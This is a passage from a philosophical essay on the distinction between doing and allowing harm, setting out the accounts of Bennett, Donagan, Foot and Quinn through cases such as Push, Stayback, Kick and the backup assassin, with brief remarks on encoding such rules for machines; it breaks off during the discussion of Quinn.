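# Doing Harm and Allowing Harm: Bennett's Count of Ways, Woollard's Substantial Facts, the Removal of Barriers, and Their Formalization

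## What separates doing harm from allowing it

A man who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while a man who watches a swimmer drown with a life preserver at his feet allows harm. Most people think that holding the swimmer under needs a much stronger justification. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about where the line between doing and allowing harm runs and whether it matters morally as much as people think. The answer bears on whether a doctor who may let a patient die may also kill the patient, and on how much people in rich countries owe to those dying of malnutrition elsewhere.

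Jonathan Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention* (1993), reduced the contrast between doing and allowing to two stories about a vehicle on a slope that ends at a cliff. In Push, the vehicle stands unbraked on the slope. Agent pushes it, and it rolls over the edge. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling. Agent could stop it by putting a rock in its path but does not, and it rolls over the edge. Bennett takes it as indisputable that Agent makes the vehicle crash in Push and allows it to crash in Stayback, and he holds that an analysis should at least classify both cases correctly and show how it does so. Neither story includes a victim or a motive, so the difference must lie in how Agent's conduct is connected to the crash.

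### Upshots and relevance

The upshot is the outcome whose relation to the agent is in question, here the crash. An agent is relevant to an upshot when the upshot depends in some way on a fact about the agent's conduct. In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett (1983) explained that conduct is relevant to a state of affairs if it can determine whether the probability of that state of affairs is 0 or 1. Smaller differences in probability also count, but the all-or-nothing case is easier to think about. The gate at a railway crossing may stand open because a man opened it or because he did not close it, and he is relevant either way. The Emperor of Japan did not open it and could not have closed it, so he is not relevant.

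Relevance in this sense requires neither a duty nor knowledge. If a woman dies in a fire at midnight and a telephone call would have woken her, everyone who could have called her is relevant to her death. Bennett accepts this implication. Ignorance may well excuse all those people, but only if there is something to excuse. If the definition required knowledge, we could not ask whether ignorance excuses the man who failed to close the gate as fully as it excuses a man who opened it unknowingly.

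In Push, the vehicle would have stayed on the slope if Agent had not pushed it. In Stayback, it would have stopped if Agent had put the rock in place. Philosophers say that an upshot counterfactually depends on an agent's behavior when it would not have occurred if the agent had behaved differently. Since the crash depends on Agent's behavior in this way in both cases, counterfactual dependence cannot be what separates them. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, pressed the point with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells. Suppose that an agent does harm whenever the harm would not have occurred without the agent's actual reaction to the situation. A bystander watches Maude drown and refuses to save her. Maude would have lived without that refusal, so by this definition the bystander does harm, as does everyone else who allows harm.

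The best-known theories of causation do not support the suggestion that a person who does harm causes it while a person who allows harm does not. In the rough form of David Lewis's analysis, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. John Mackie defines a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. If houseplants die because their owner did not water them, the owner's failure is a cause under either definition. Bennett (1980) makes the same point in *Morality and Consequences* about a door that slams because someone did not grab it. Some philosophers hold instead that a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect, which would exclude the owner's failure. But the owner could still have saved the plants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing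 Harm* point out that such a theory makes it doubtful that people are responsible only for what they cause.

Simple counterfactual dependence also fails in cases of pre-emption. Suppose that a second person stood ready to push the vehicle if Agent did not. The vehicle would have gone over the cliff without Agent's push, yet it went over because Agent pushed it. Fiona Woollard concludes from such cases, in *Most Ways I Could Move*, that relevance is not simple counterfactual dependence. In her overview *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, she traces several failed analyses to the assumption that anyone who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. Relevance is not always causal either. Someone who has promised not to sit down breaks the promise by sitting, but the sitting does not cause the breach. The definition of relevance therefore uses the loose phrase "in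 some way". Woollard does not tighten it in *Most Ways I Could Move*, and relies on people's ability to pick out the relevant fact unaided. For example, people would say that the vehicle crashed because Agent pushed it, but not that it crashed because he pushed it with his right hand.

### Four distinctions to keep apart from this one

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, holds that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. If Foot is right, people can do harm by omission, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the same as the distinction between acting and omitting. But the example depends on the actor having agreed to appear, since everyone else in town also failed to walk on stage and did not spoil the performance.

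Conversely, an action may count as merely allowing harm, as when someone in Woollard's example moves a life preserver out of a drowning man's reach. It may be permissible to take it to save one's own life, but impermissible to hold the man's head under water for the same reason. Moving the life preserver is still harder to justify than failing to throw it, since one may not move it merely to protect one's savings. Woollard infers that commonsense morality gives weight both to the distinction between doing and allowing harm and to the distinction between acting and not acting. Bennett and Warren Quinn, by contrast, based their accounts on something close to the second distinction, though Bennett preferred to speak of positive and negative facts about conduct.

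The distinction between intending and foreseeing harm is easier to separate from the distinction between doing and allowing it. A driver who runs into a pedestrian to avoid killing a larger number of people kills her without intending her death. Conversely, someone may intentionally let a child drown to inherit the child's fortune. Moral philosophers treat the weight of intention separately, under the doctrine of double effect. Woollard, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, argues that anyone who denies that consequences alone determine what is right needs both this doctrine and the doctrine of doing and allowing, or replacements for them.

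People also say "allow" when they mean "make possible without making certain". In discussions of the problem of evil, someone may say that God did not make a murder occur but only allowed it. That contrast is between degrees of probability, which don't settle whether someone does harm or allows it. A poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals, leaving him a 20 per cent chance of survival, still kills him if he dies. The only person able to water a plant allows it to die if she leaves it dry, even though its death is then certain.

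Finally, doing harm is not the same as acting wrongly. Killing in self-defence can be permissible, and letting one's own children starve is appalling. If "doing" meant the worse way of being relevant to a harm, the claim that doing is worse would be true by definition. Ordinary speech makes it easy to confuse the two. Bennett noticed in the 1980 lecture that whether people say someone killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whose job it was to water it. He therefore wanted to draw the line in terms with no moral content, so that its moral importance could be a separate question. Some later accounts depart from this by bringing in people's rights over objects.

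### The doctrine of doing and allowing

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The word "merely" keeps the more lenient standard from applying to conduct that does both, which Sarah McGrath has argued is possible. Woollard's overview introduces the doctrine with a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. The worker sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two passengers would die if the worker stopped to free him, and it seems at least permissible to drive on. In a second case, the boulder is blocking the road, and the only way to reach the hospital in time is to push it towards Charlie. Pushing it seems impermissible, although the choice is still between two lives and one.

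Woollard thinks that giving up the doctrine would require a radical revision of ordinary morality. If allowing harm were as hard to justify as doing it, people would have to make constant sacrifices to save strangers. If doing harm were as easy to justify as allowing it, they could kill to protect their personal projects. A convinced consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, may accept this revision.

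Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine on the basis of rights. Quinn took it to concern how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame the agent deserves when nothing justifies the act. For example, the police can override a householder's right to privacy more easily than an ordinary citizen can, but when the police break in without justification, their conduct is if anything worse than a citizen's. Blame, in Quinn's view, depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. An unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can therefore be equally bad, even though killing is far harder to justify.

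The doctrine is also limited to cases where other things are equal, and they seldom are. Bennett's 1983 paper gives two reasons. It is usually easier to avoid opening a gate than to close one, and people more often know what will follow from what they do than from what they leave undone. Either difference would make typical cases of doing harm worse than typical cases of allowing it, even if the doctrine were false.

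In 1975 James Rachels compared two cases meant to differ only in whether a man kills or lets die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and refrains from saving him. Rachels judged the two men's behaviour equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected in 1988 to generalizing from this pair. Doing so requires that a factor which matters in one pair of cases matter in every pair, which in turn assumes that the moral status of an act is a sum to which each factor contributes a separate amount. If factors multiplied instead, the same factor could double a large total and leave a total of zero unchanged. Someone could also describe an equally well-matched pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. By Rachels's reasoning, the two pairs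 together would prove that killing both is and is not worse.

Bennett, who thought the distinction morally neutral, also disliked arguments of this kind. If two men each tortured a victim for hours, and one also made his assistant an insincere promise, nobody would notice that the other man was slightly better, though insincere promises are bad. The wickedness of Smith and Jones may hide a difference in the same way. Scott Hill has argued that the two cases are not well matched, since Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith had no option of letting his cousin die. Frances Kamm suggests that it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. Hill and Kamm both rely on further intuitions that Rachels was free to reject. Given Quinn's point about justification, I think Smith and Jones are the wrong cases to consult, because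 neither man has any justification, so their equal guilt is no evidence about how much justification each act would need.

Examples in favor of the doctrine are no more decisive. Most people would condemn a surgeon who killed one healthy person and used the organs to save five patients. Bennett compares this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a line where it will kill one. Here too the choice is between doing harm to one and allowing harm to five, but most people approve of diverting the trolley, so their horror at the surgeon must have some source besides the doctrine. Kamm's variant, with five people on each line, gives the doctrine some support. It seems plain that a bystander must not divert the trolley in this case, whereas if doing and allowing harm weighed the same, it would not matter whether the bystander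 did.

### Three families of account

Bennett's deeper challenge, which *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* lists beside Rachels's case, is that any acceptable analysis of the distinction will make it implausible that the distinction matters morally. Assessing this challenge requires an analysis. Modal accounts draw the line by comparing what the agent did with what else the agent could have done, or with what would have happened without the agent's intervention. On process accounts, an agent does harm if the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it. Woollard states the best version of Foot's view this way in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*. A third group of accounts starts from cases in which someone withdraws aid or removes some other barrier to harm, and some of these accounts put such cases in a separate category.

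People don't have to choose among these accounts in everyday life, because they agree about Push and Stayback and can argue about other cases as they arise. Someone who writes a rule for a machine has to decide in advance whether the rule will use a measure of the machine's possible movements, a model of the causal sequence, or a record of who supplied which barrier. The programmer cannot leave the relevant fact to intuition, as Woollard does. The reasons behind the rule may also need to be reconsidered. Kamm has pointed out that a prohibition based on the moral status of victims applies to a self-driving car much as it does to a human driver, whereas one based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience.

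The accounts give different verdicts on a third vehicle story, which Bennett calls Kick. The vehicle is rolling, a rock in its path would stop it, and Agent kicks the rock away. Suppose Agent is a robot under a rule that forbids it to do harm but permits it to allow harm, and a person is at the foot of the cliff. On Bennett's account, the rule forbids the kick. On Foot's, as most readers understand it, the rule permits the kick, because removing a barrier is a way of allowing harm. On the account Jeff McMahan published in 1993, the verdict depends on who put the rock there, which the story doesn't say.

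## Counting the ways an agent could have moved: Bennett and his rivals, 1966 to 1995

Bennett first distinguished two kinds of relevance in a 1966 article, *Whatever the Consequences*. He rebuilt the account in his 1980 lectures, compared it with its best rival in 1993, and gave it a final form in *The Act Itself* (1995). That book's chapter *Positive/Negative* contains the shortest version, which says that a person allows something to happen if the explanation needs only a negative fact about that person's conduct. Applying this definition requires knowing which fact an explanation needs and what makes a fact negative.

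### Facts in place of acts

In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham sorted actions into positive and negative ones, and defined negative acts as those that consist in keeping at rest. But a man who fails to pay a debt need not be at rest when the payment falls due, and Agent in Stayback may be making a daisy chain as the vehicle rolls past. Bennett argued in 1980 that if an action is the whole of what someone is up to at a given moment, it cannot be negative in itself. Some negative descriptions fit it, but that is true of everything. Facts, however, can be negative. The fact that Agent does not put the rock in the vehicle's path is negative, while the fact that Agent makes a daisy chain is not, though both are about the same stretch of behaviour.

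In the 1993 paper, Bennett gives a rule for picking out the fact about Agent's conduct that matters. Suppose someone wants to explain the crash in full, starting from the last moment when Agent could have affected it. Let E be everything relevant about Agent's surroundings at that moment. The explanation also needs a proposition A about Agent's conduct that, together with E, causally implies the crash. Bennett's rule is to take the weakest (least informative) such A.

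In Stayback, the fact that Agent smiled does not complete the explanation. The fact that he turned and walked away completes it but contains more than the explanation needs. The fact that he did not put the rock in the path is exactly enough. In Push, countless negative facts are true of Agent, such as that he does not stand on his head, but none of them implies that a stationary vehicle will go over a cliff. The explanation needs the fact that he pushed it hard enough to start it moving.

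### The square of possible movements

The word "not" is a poor guide to which facts are negative. Bennett imagined a sceptic who invents the verb "ose", meaning not to close a gate. We could then say that the keeper who left the railway crossing open osed the gate, which sounds like something he did. A distinction that depended on which verbs English happens to have could hardly support a moral principle.

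Bennett's solution adapts an idea he found in Kant and A. J. Ayer, that a negative proposition has very little content. Someone who learns only that a friend is not in Sri Lanka still knows almost nothing about where the friend is. Bennett could not make this work for propositions in general, so he restricted it to the ways one agent could move at one time. A square can represent Agent's behaviour space, with each point standing for one completely specific way Agent could have moved at that moment, including keeping still. Any proposition about Agent's conduct corresponds to the region containing all the movements that would have made it true. The proposition is negative if that region covers nearly the whole square, and positive if it covers only a small part.

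Most regions contain infinitely many points, so nobody can compare their sizes by counting. Bennett instead compares how specific the propositions are, though Woollard thinks this method can produce contradictory results. In the vehicle stories, at least, one region seems clearly larger than the other. In Stayback, a few dozen kinds of movement would get the rock into the vehicle's path. Each has a near miss, such as the same swing of the left foot a little to one side, that would look like a failed attempt to move the rock. The near misses take up as much of the square as the rescues, and most of Agent's other possible movements would not look like an attempt at all. "Agent does not put the rock in the path" therefore fills almost the whole square. By similar reasoning, "Agent pushes the vehicle" fills only a small part of the square for Push. The same is true of Kick, because few movements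 would have dislodged the rock.

The weakest proposition that completes the explanation is true of all and only the movements that would have led to the upshot. One can therefore divide the square directly into the movements that would have led to the upshot and those that would not, without first finding the fact. The agent allows the upshot if most of the agent's possible movements would have led to it, and does it if only a few would have. If neither region is much larger than the other, Bennett's question has no answer.

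The square contains only bodily movements, although the same movement can amount to different actions in different places. A kick that dislodges a rock on a hillside might score a goal on a football field. Bennett replies that a full description of the movement and its surroundings settles what the agent has done. Intentions do not affect whether something is an omission. Woollard points out that fasting differs from simply not eating because of the person's reasons, but is still an omission.

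### Imagining the agent away

A simpler test compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had never existed. If the harm would have occurred anyway, the agent merely allowed it. The test correctly counts holding a swimmer's head under water as doing harm and only watching a swimmer drown as allowing it. Kagan discussed the test in 1989 and gave a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The new king refuses, and the younger brother starves. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat. The test therefore implies that the new king kills his brother, although he plainly only lets him die.

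Kagan's wording causes a further problem because it refers to whether the victim would have been better off. In another of his cases, a king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She would have been worse off without him, so the test implies that he does her no harm. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests asking about the particular harm instead, which here is the wound. This solves the stabbing case but not the case of the starving brother.

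Another test is what would have happened if the agent had merely been absent from the scene. This gives the right result for the new king, since his brother would still have been penniless and hungry if the king had been away that day. But it fails in Bennett's version of Stayback in which a fool sets the vehicle rolling only because he sees Agent standing there. The vehicle would have stayed where it was if Agent had been absent, so by this test Agent makes it crash.

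Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, found a case in which the test errs in the opposite direction. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, or never existed, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. By both tests, Franz merely allowed the death. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness does not reduce Franz's wrongdoing.

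### Donagan's abstention test

To rescue the absence test, Bennett supposes the agent absent only in the sense that the person exercises no agency, while the body stays where it is. He found this idea in Alan Donagan's *The Theory of Morality* (1977) and thought it the only serious rival to his own.

Donagan imagines what would happen if an agent lost all power to act while everything else, including her own body and mind, went on changing according to the laws of nature. The agent causes whatever would not have happened in that situation. Bennett illustrates this with three ways a woman's head may move. If a brick hits it, her agency is not involved. If she nods, she intervenes in the course of events. If she feels a sneeze coming that she could suppress, and decides to let it come, she abstains from intervening.

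Bennett changed Donagan's version in two ways. Donagan held that if one person starts a fire that another could have stopped, the second has not allowed it to start, because it began through human agency. Bennett treats the involvement of other agents as a separate question. Donagan also sometimes wrote as if a person must actually abstain from acting to allow something, but almost nobody abstains entirely. Even the agent in Stayback is shuffling his feet or making a daisy chain. On Bennett's revised test, a person allows an upshot if he could have prevented it and it would still have occurred had he not exercised his agency at all.

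In the square, abstention is a single point, and the test is whether that point lies among the movements that lead to the upshot, which can be checked without measuring regions. A later rule for planning software is similar, with an empty action in place of abstention. Bennett's own test requires knowledge of both regions, because the movements that lead to an upshot may seem few but could be almost everything a severely disabled person can do. The two tests agree for most upshots, because whatever would have happened without any exercise of agency would usually also have happened after almost anything the agent did.

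They disagree when the agent's body, left to itself, would make a specific movement. In a case from *The Act Itself*, an alarm will go off if Henry presses a button, and he suppresses a spasm that would have jerked his hand onto it. By Donagan's test, Henry keeps the alarm silent, because it would have sounded if he had not exercised his agency. Most people would say he merely refrained from setting it off. Bennett also gives a version of Push in which Agent feels a spasm coming that will make him shove the vehicle, and lets it happen although he could stop it. By Donagan's test, he only allows the vehicle to roll away, even though his own body pushes it.

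Howard-Snyder objects to Donagan with a case that involves no spasm. A crash wakes a man sleeping on a hillside, and he sees a large rock rolling towards him. If he moves aside, the rock will gather speed and kill some children farther down. He tenses his muscles and stays where he is, and the rock injures him but stops. Since his sleeping body would have stopped it too, Donagan's test implies that he merely allowed the rock to stop. She also doubts that it is clear what one should imagine when applying the test, for instance whether the agent is asleep or in a trance. Neither would help with Franz, since Hans could just as well have taken over from a colleague in a trance.

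Bennett did not conclude that Donagan was wrong. He thought that people are guided sometimes by the idea of abstention and sometimes by that of negativeness, and that they speak confidently of allowing only when both apply. The ordinary distinction gives them no way to settle odd cases in which only one does. He admitted that it might seem grotesque to discuss twitches when trying to resolve a crucial problem about how people understand themselves. But he could not avoid them, because the tests can give different results only if there is a specific movement that the body would make without the agent.

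### Henry keeps still

Critics' most common objection to the 1966 article was that, on Bennett's account, a person could do something by not moving. Bennett illustrated this himself in 1980 by imagining Henry in a sealed room where fine metallic dust hangs in the air. If Henry keeps perfectly still for two minutes, some of the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit.

Quinn used a pair of cases of this kind in 1989, and added a victim called Bill. In Immobility 1, the closed circuit sets off an explosion that kills Bill, and any movement by Henry would keep the dust from settling. In Immobility 2, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves, and Bill is safe as long as Henry stays still. Keeping still takes up a minute part of Henry's square. On Bennett's account, therefore, Henry kills Bill if he sits still in Immobility 1, and merely lets him die if he waves an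 arm in Immobility 2. Most people would say the reverse, and their moral judgments fit that answer. It seems that Henry may sit still in the dusty room if that is the only way to rescue five other people, but he may not set off the motion detector to rescue five.

Some critics inferred that immobility can never amount to doing. In *The Act Itself*, Bennett gives a counterexample in which Agent finds himself sitting on Patient's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. It seems right to say that he kills her by staying put. This refutes the general claim, but it does not answer Quinn's cases. Agent's weight is crushing Patient, whereas nothing passes from Henry to Bill in Immobility 1, and the square does not show this difference.

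Bennett also tried to explain why people misjudge Henry. Keeping still is usually one of many ways to leave things as they are, and it takes ingenuity to devise a case in which almost any movement would prevent the result. When people hear that something happened because someone stayed still, they may therefore assume too quickly that the person allowed it. An example from Howard-Snyder makes this explanation harder to believe. A camper sees a raccoon eating his food and decides not to ring a nearby bell that would frighten it away, so he allows the raccoon to eat. If bells surrounded him so closely that any movement would ring one, and he stayed still as before, it seems that he would still be allowing the raccoon to eat. By Bennett's test, however, the extra bells would turn his allowing into a doing. The judgment begins with an ordinary case of allowing, and it is hard to see why more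 bells should change it.

Bennett's third reply draws on Donagan. Suppose Henry has a terrible itch and has to strain to keep still. His body would move if he let it, so both tests now imply that he brings about the explosion, and Bennett expects readers to find this more acceptable. If Henry is relaxed instead, the tests disagree. Bennett suggests that people then fall back on the rule of thumb that rest is allowing and movement is doing.

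This may well explain part of what people think about Henry. If he is relaxed in both of Quinn's cases, the abstention test gives the ordinary verdict each time. But Bennett's theory also predicts that people will be unsure when the tests disagree, and the judgments Quinn relies on are quite firm. Hardly anybody agreed with Bennett about Henry, and someone once asked him what would make him give up his analysis. He answered that ordinary speech may depart from the concept that usually guides it, and that an intuition against his analysis is not a rival analysis. Bennett could answer almost any counterexample this way, but each one makes it less plausible that people had his distinction in mind to begin with.

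### The assassin with a backup

Howard-Snyder's best-known objection concerns an agent who acts rather than keeps still. A. Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows he could shoot Baxter instead. He shoots Victor, who dies instantly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Sassan's square divides into 1,000 equal parts. He shoots Victor in 5 of them and Baxter in another 5. In the remaining 990 he does something else, and Baxter shoots Victor. Victor therefore dies in 995 of the 1,000, so by Bennett's test Sassan merely lets him die. The rule about the weakest fact gives the same result. Given that Baxter is ready to fire, the weakest fact about Sassan that guarantees Victor's death is that he did not stop Baxter, which is a negative fact. Yet Sassan pulled the trigger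 and his bullet killed Victor, and Howard-Snyder thinks it impossible to find a clearer case of killing.

A defender of Bennett might say that Sassan did bring about Victor's actual death, since Baxter would have caused a different one. Howard-Snyder replies that particular deaths are events, while Bennett's account concerns facts. Bennett himself suggested making the upshot the fact that Victor died at a certain time, or no later than that time. If most of Sassan's other movements would have led to a later death, then Sassan is positively relevant to Victor's dying when he did. But a small change to the story removes the delay. If Victor is exposed to gunfire for only a fraction of a second, and Baxter stands closer or has a faster gun, Baxter could wait to see whether Sassan fires and still kill Victor at exactly the same moment.

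Describing the upshot more narrowly does not help either. One could say that Sassan is positively relevant to Victor's being killed by Sassan, but this assumes that Sassan killed him, which the account was supposed to establish. One could instead say that Sassan is positively relevant to Victor's being killed by this particular bullet. Howard-Snyder responds by suggesting a case in which Baxter has a switch that makes Sassan's gun go off if Sassan does not pull the trigger, so that the same bullet kills Victor either way.

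The same story is a counterexample to the other modal tests. Baxter would have fired if Sassan had lost the power to act, and if Sassan had never existed, the organisation that employs the assassins would presumably have sent someone else. Woollard attributes the tests' failure to the assumption that an agent must make the difference to whether harm occurs. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, she changes the story by putting Baxter behind a bulletproof shield, so that Victor will die whatever Sassan does. Sassan still does Victor harm by shooting him.

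Woollard would keep the square but use it only to classify the relevant fact as positive or negative. One first identifies the fact about Sassan through which Victor died, and then counts the movements that would have made that fact true, rather than the movements that lead to Victor's death. Victor died because Sassan pulled the trigger, and few of Sassan's possible movements would have involved pulling it, so the fact is positive. If Sassan had made a daisy chain and left the shooting to Baxter, the relevant fact would have been that he did not shoot Baxter, which is negative. Both answers are right, but the method gives up Bennett's rule for finding the relevant fact, since that rule picks out Sassan's failure to stop Baxter even when Sassan fires. Some other theory therefore has to show that Victor died because Sassan pulled the trigger.

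### Why Bennett denies that the distinction matters

Bennett thought that anyone who understood his distinction would see that it has no basic moral significance, meaning significance that does not derive from some other factor. If a person's conduct leads to a disaster, they cannot be less to blame merely because most of the other movements available would have led to the same disaster. In 1993 he conceded that this is so obvious only because he measures the square by movements, and that another measure might make it less obvious, though he had not found one that worked.

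The 1980 lectures extend the conclusion from positive and negative relevance to killing and letting die. Bennett first sets aside cases that people describe both ways, such as unplugging a respirator. The remaining lettings die are cases of negative relevance with something added, such as knowledge of what would happen or some responsibility for preventing it. If these additions make any difference, they make the conduct worse. The remaining killings are cases of positive relevance in which no other agent intervenes and the death does not depend on a chain of coincidences. Hiring a murderer is no better than committing murder, and it does not matter in itself whether a kicked rock sends a wave straight at an angler or the wave reaches him only because a control gate happens to be open. So letting someone die is no better than killing, other things being equal, because letting die is no better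 than negative relevance to a death, which is no better than positive relevance, which is no better than killing. The argument does not obviously cover Sassan, whose killing of Victor is a case of negative relevance by Bennett's count.

Donagan's distinction is less obviously without moral significance, but Bennett could find no reason to think that it has any. If my agency played no part in a death, I did nothing wrong in connection with it. Bennett calls it a muddle to extend part of this innocence to a death that would have occurred even without my agency. A person who could have prevented a death and chose not to was involved in it through that choice, whatever would have happened if he had been asleep. Donagan himself seems to have had little faith in his test's moral significance, since he did not use it when he defended moral absolutism against an argument of Bennett's that depended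 on counting movements.

Bennett still had to explain why almost everyone thinks that killing is worse than letting die. As with the gate, he argues that avoiding harm one does is usually less of a burden, in pain, difficulty, expense or boredom, than avoiding harm one allows, which makes typical killings worse than typical lettings die. To avoid killing someone, a person usually has only to stay out of a small region of the square, and the large remainder is likely to contain a way of behaving that is little burden. To save someone, a person has to get into a small region, and every way of doing so may be burdensome. Bennett compares this difference to that between being banished from Liechtenstein, which leaves the rest of the world open, and being banished to it.

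The correlation has exceptions. Preventing harm can be as easy as telephoning for an ambulance. In Howard-Snyder's example, someone hanging from a rope above a child at the bottom of a well may find it very hard not to kill the child, since that requires holding on. If Bennett is right, these exceptions should reverse the usual judgment, and there should be no moral difference between doing and allowing harm when they are equally hard to avoid.

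That conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who spends money on himself while others starve. Bennett answered in 1980 that people may give extra weight to their own interests and to those of their family and friends, especially to the projects that give their lives a shape. But if killing and letting die are morally equal, people who do harm can use the same excuse. If I need not help someone when helping would ruin my career, then I may also, other things being equal, actively prevent that person from getting help when my career requires it. Thoreau wrote that he would probably not forsake his calling even to save the universe from annihilation. Bennett remarked that Thoreau should then also refuse to forsake it if the calling itself were destroying the universe. Most defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would take this as a reason to reject Bennett's premise.

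Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, accepted Bennett's analysis for the sake of argument and still found a moral difference. When people deliberate, they have a duty to notice that a plan may harm someone. Nobody can consider every foreseeable consequence, so the duty covers only harms that a person of normal abilities would notice with reasonable care. According to Woollard, a harm is easy to notice when it would occur if the agent carried out the plan and would not occur otherwise.

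Suppose that Agent plans to run along a path for exercise, and that he will knock the vehicle over the cliff if he does. Few of his possible movements would destroy the vehicle, so if he does not run, it will almost certainly survive. Because its destruction depends on his plan in this way, the harm is easy to notice. If the vehicle is already rolling and he runs past without stopping it, most of the other things he might have done would also have left it rolling. Giving up the run would not by itself save the vehicle, so he is less likely to think of the vehicle when deciding whether to run. An agent who overlooks a harm he does has therefore usually deliberated badly, while one who overlooks a harm he allows may not have.

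Woollard limits the argument to harms that are side effects of an otherwise legitimate plan, since agents can hardly overlook a harm that is their goal or their means to it. The argument also does not show that either Sassan or a bystander watching someone drown needs a stronger justification than the other, because both know that someone is about to die.

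## Tracing the sequence that leads to the harm: Foot, Quinn and theories of causal process, 1967 to 2004

Bennett's square gives no reason to say that Victor died because Sassan pulled the trigger rather than because Sassan failed to stop Baxter. Most people would say the reason is that a sequence of events ran from Sassan's gun to Victor's body, while Baxter never fired. Philippa Foot had based an account of doing and allowing on such sequences in her 1967 article, and she developed it further in the 1980s.

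### Foot's four relations

Foot begins by observing that people think of an event as the result of a particular sequence. Whether an agent does harm or allows it depends on the agent's relation to the harmful sequence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds four such relations in her work. Bennett's later vehicle stories illustrate three of them. In Push, Agent initiates the sequence by setting the vehicle rolling. In Stayback, he forbears to prevent it by not stopping the vehicle when he could. In Kick, he enables it to continue by removing a barrier that would have stopped the vehicle. The fourth relation is sustaining, which means keeping a sequence going when it would otherwise have ended. If the vehicle were slowing on a level stretch and Agent gave it another shove, he would sustain its progress towards the cliff. For Foot, initiating and sustaining are ways of doing harm,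 while enabling and forbearing to prevent are ways of allowing it.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, quotes Foot's examples. Someone who could warn a man that he is walking into a trap, but does not, forbears to prevent his capture. Someone who pulls out a plug enables water to flow, and someone who opens a door enables an animal to get out. Foot first wrote as if people do harm only by starting a sequence. She added sustaining a sequence in a footnote to a 1985 article, where she described it as initiating a new stage.

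In 1967, Foot used the distinction between doing and allowing harm to explain a pair of cases. A judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing and killing an innocent man. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people only by running over one. Foot thought that the judge must not kill the man but that the driver may turn, because the judge would merely allow the five to die if he refused, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way. Thomson's version of the trolley case undermines this explanation, because it seems that a bystander may also divert the trolley, even though a bystander who left it alone would merely allow the five to die.

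Foot connected the four relations to rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and it usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding goods or services. In her view, interfering means breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one, so anyone who violates a right against interference does harm rather than merely allowing it.

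### Where the account is incomplete

Many readers took Foot to mean that people allow harm only when the victim was already under threat. Quinn objected with the case of a helpful man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man plainly lets his neighbour die, though it seems odd to say the neighbour was in danger before the man left. Samuel Rickless replied that the worsening weather and the neighbour's frailty were already a threat.

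Woollard thinks that the order of events should not matter. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, she points out that the rescue worker who drives past Charlie merely allows his death whether the boulder is already rolling or will start to roll several hours later. She suggests that what matters is whether the sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. If the agent's behaviour made no difference to the sequence, nobody would say that the agent had allowed the harm, so the phrase must mean something else, but Foot never explained what.

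Foot seems to have made a mistake by looking for an earlier threat. She argued that abortion must initiate a fatal sequence, since a fetus is not in jeopardy merely because it is in the womb. Woollard replies that if an abortion only withdraws support, much as a parent does by failing to feed a child, it does not matter whether anyone would have described the fetus as in jeopardy.

Woollard later found further gaps in Foot's account. Foot does not explain how to tell enabling from sustaining. In Kick, the vehicle would have stopped at the rock, but it keeps going because of what Agent does. That fits the definitions of both sustaining and enabling, yet Foot counts sustaining as doing and enabling as allowing. Nor does she explain why enabling belongs with forbearing to prevent, or what initiating and sustaining have in common. Saying that an enabled sequence runs on by its own power would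 not help, since a vehicle that Agent has pushed also rolls downhill by its own weight. Woollard's repair depends on who owns the barrier, and would count some removals of barriers as sustaining.

McGrath's case Flood shows why the boundary matters. Bert throws a bomb onto a dam, and the water drowns the villagers downstream. The dam was a barrier, just as the plug was, so by Foot's definition Bert merely allows the villagers to drown, a description few people would accept.

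### Quinn and the most direct contribution

Quinn agreed with Foot about the importance of rights but based his account on the difference between action and inaction. On his account, an agent does harm if the agent's most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction, such as a failure to prevent it. Foot had denied that allowing always goes with omission, citing the absent actor who spoils a performance. McGrath doubts that this is an exception, since the actor may spoil the performance by allowing it to be spoiled.

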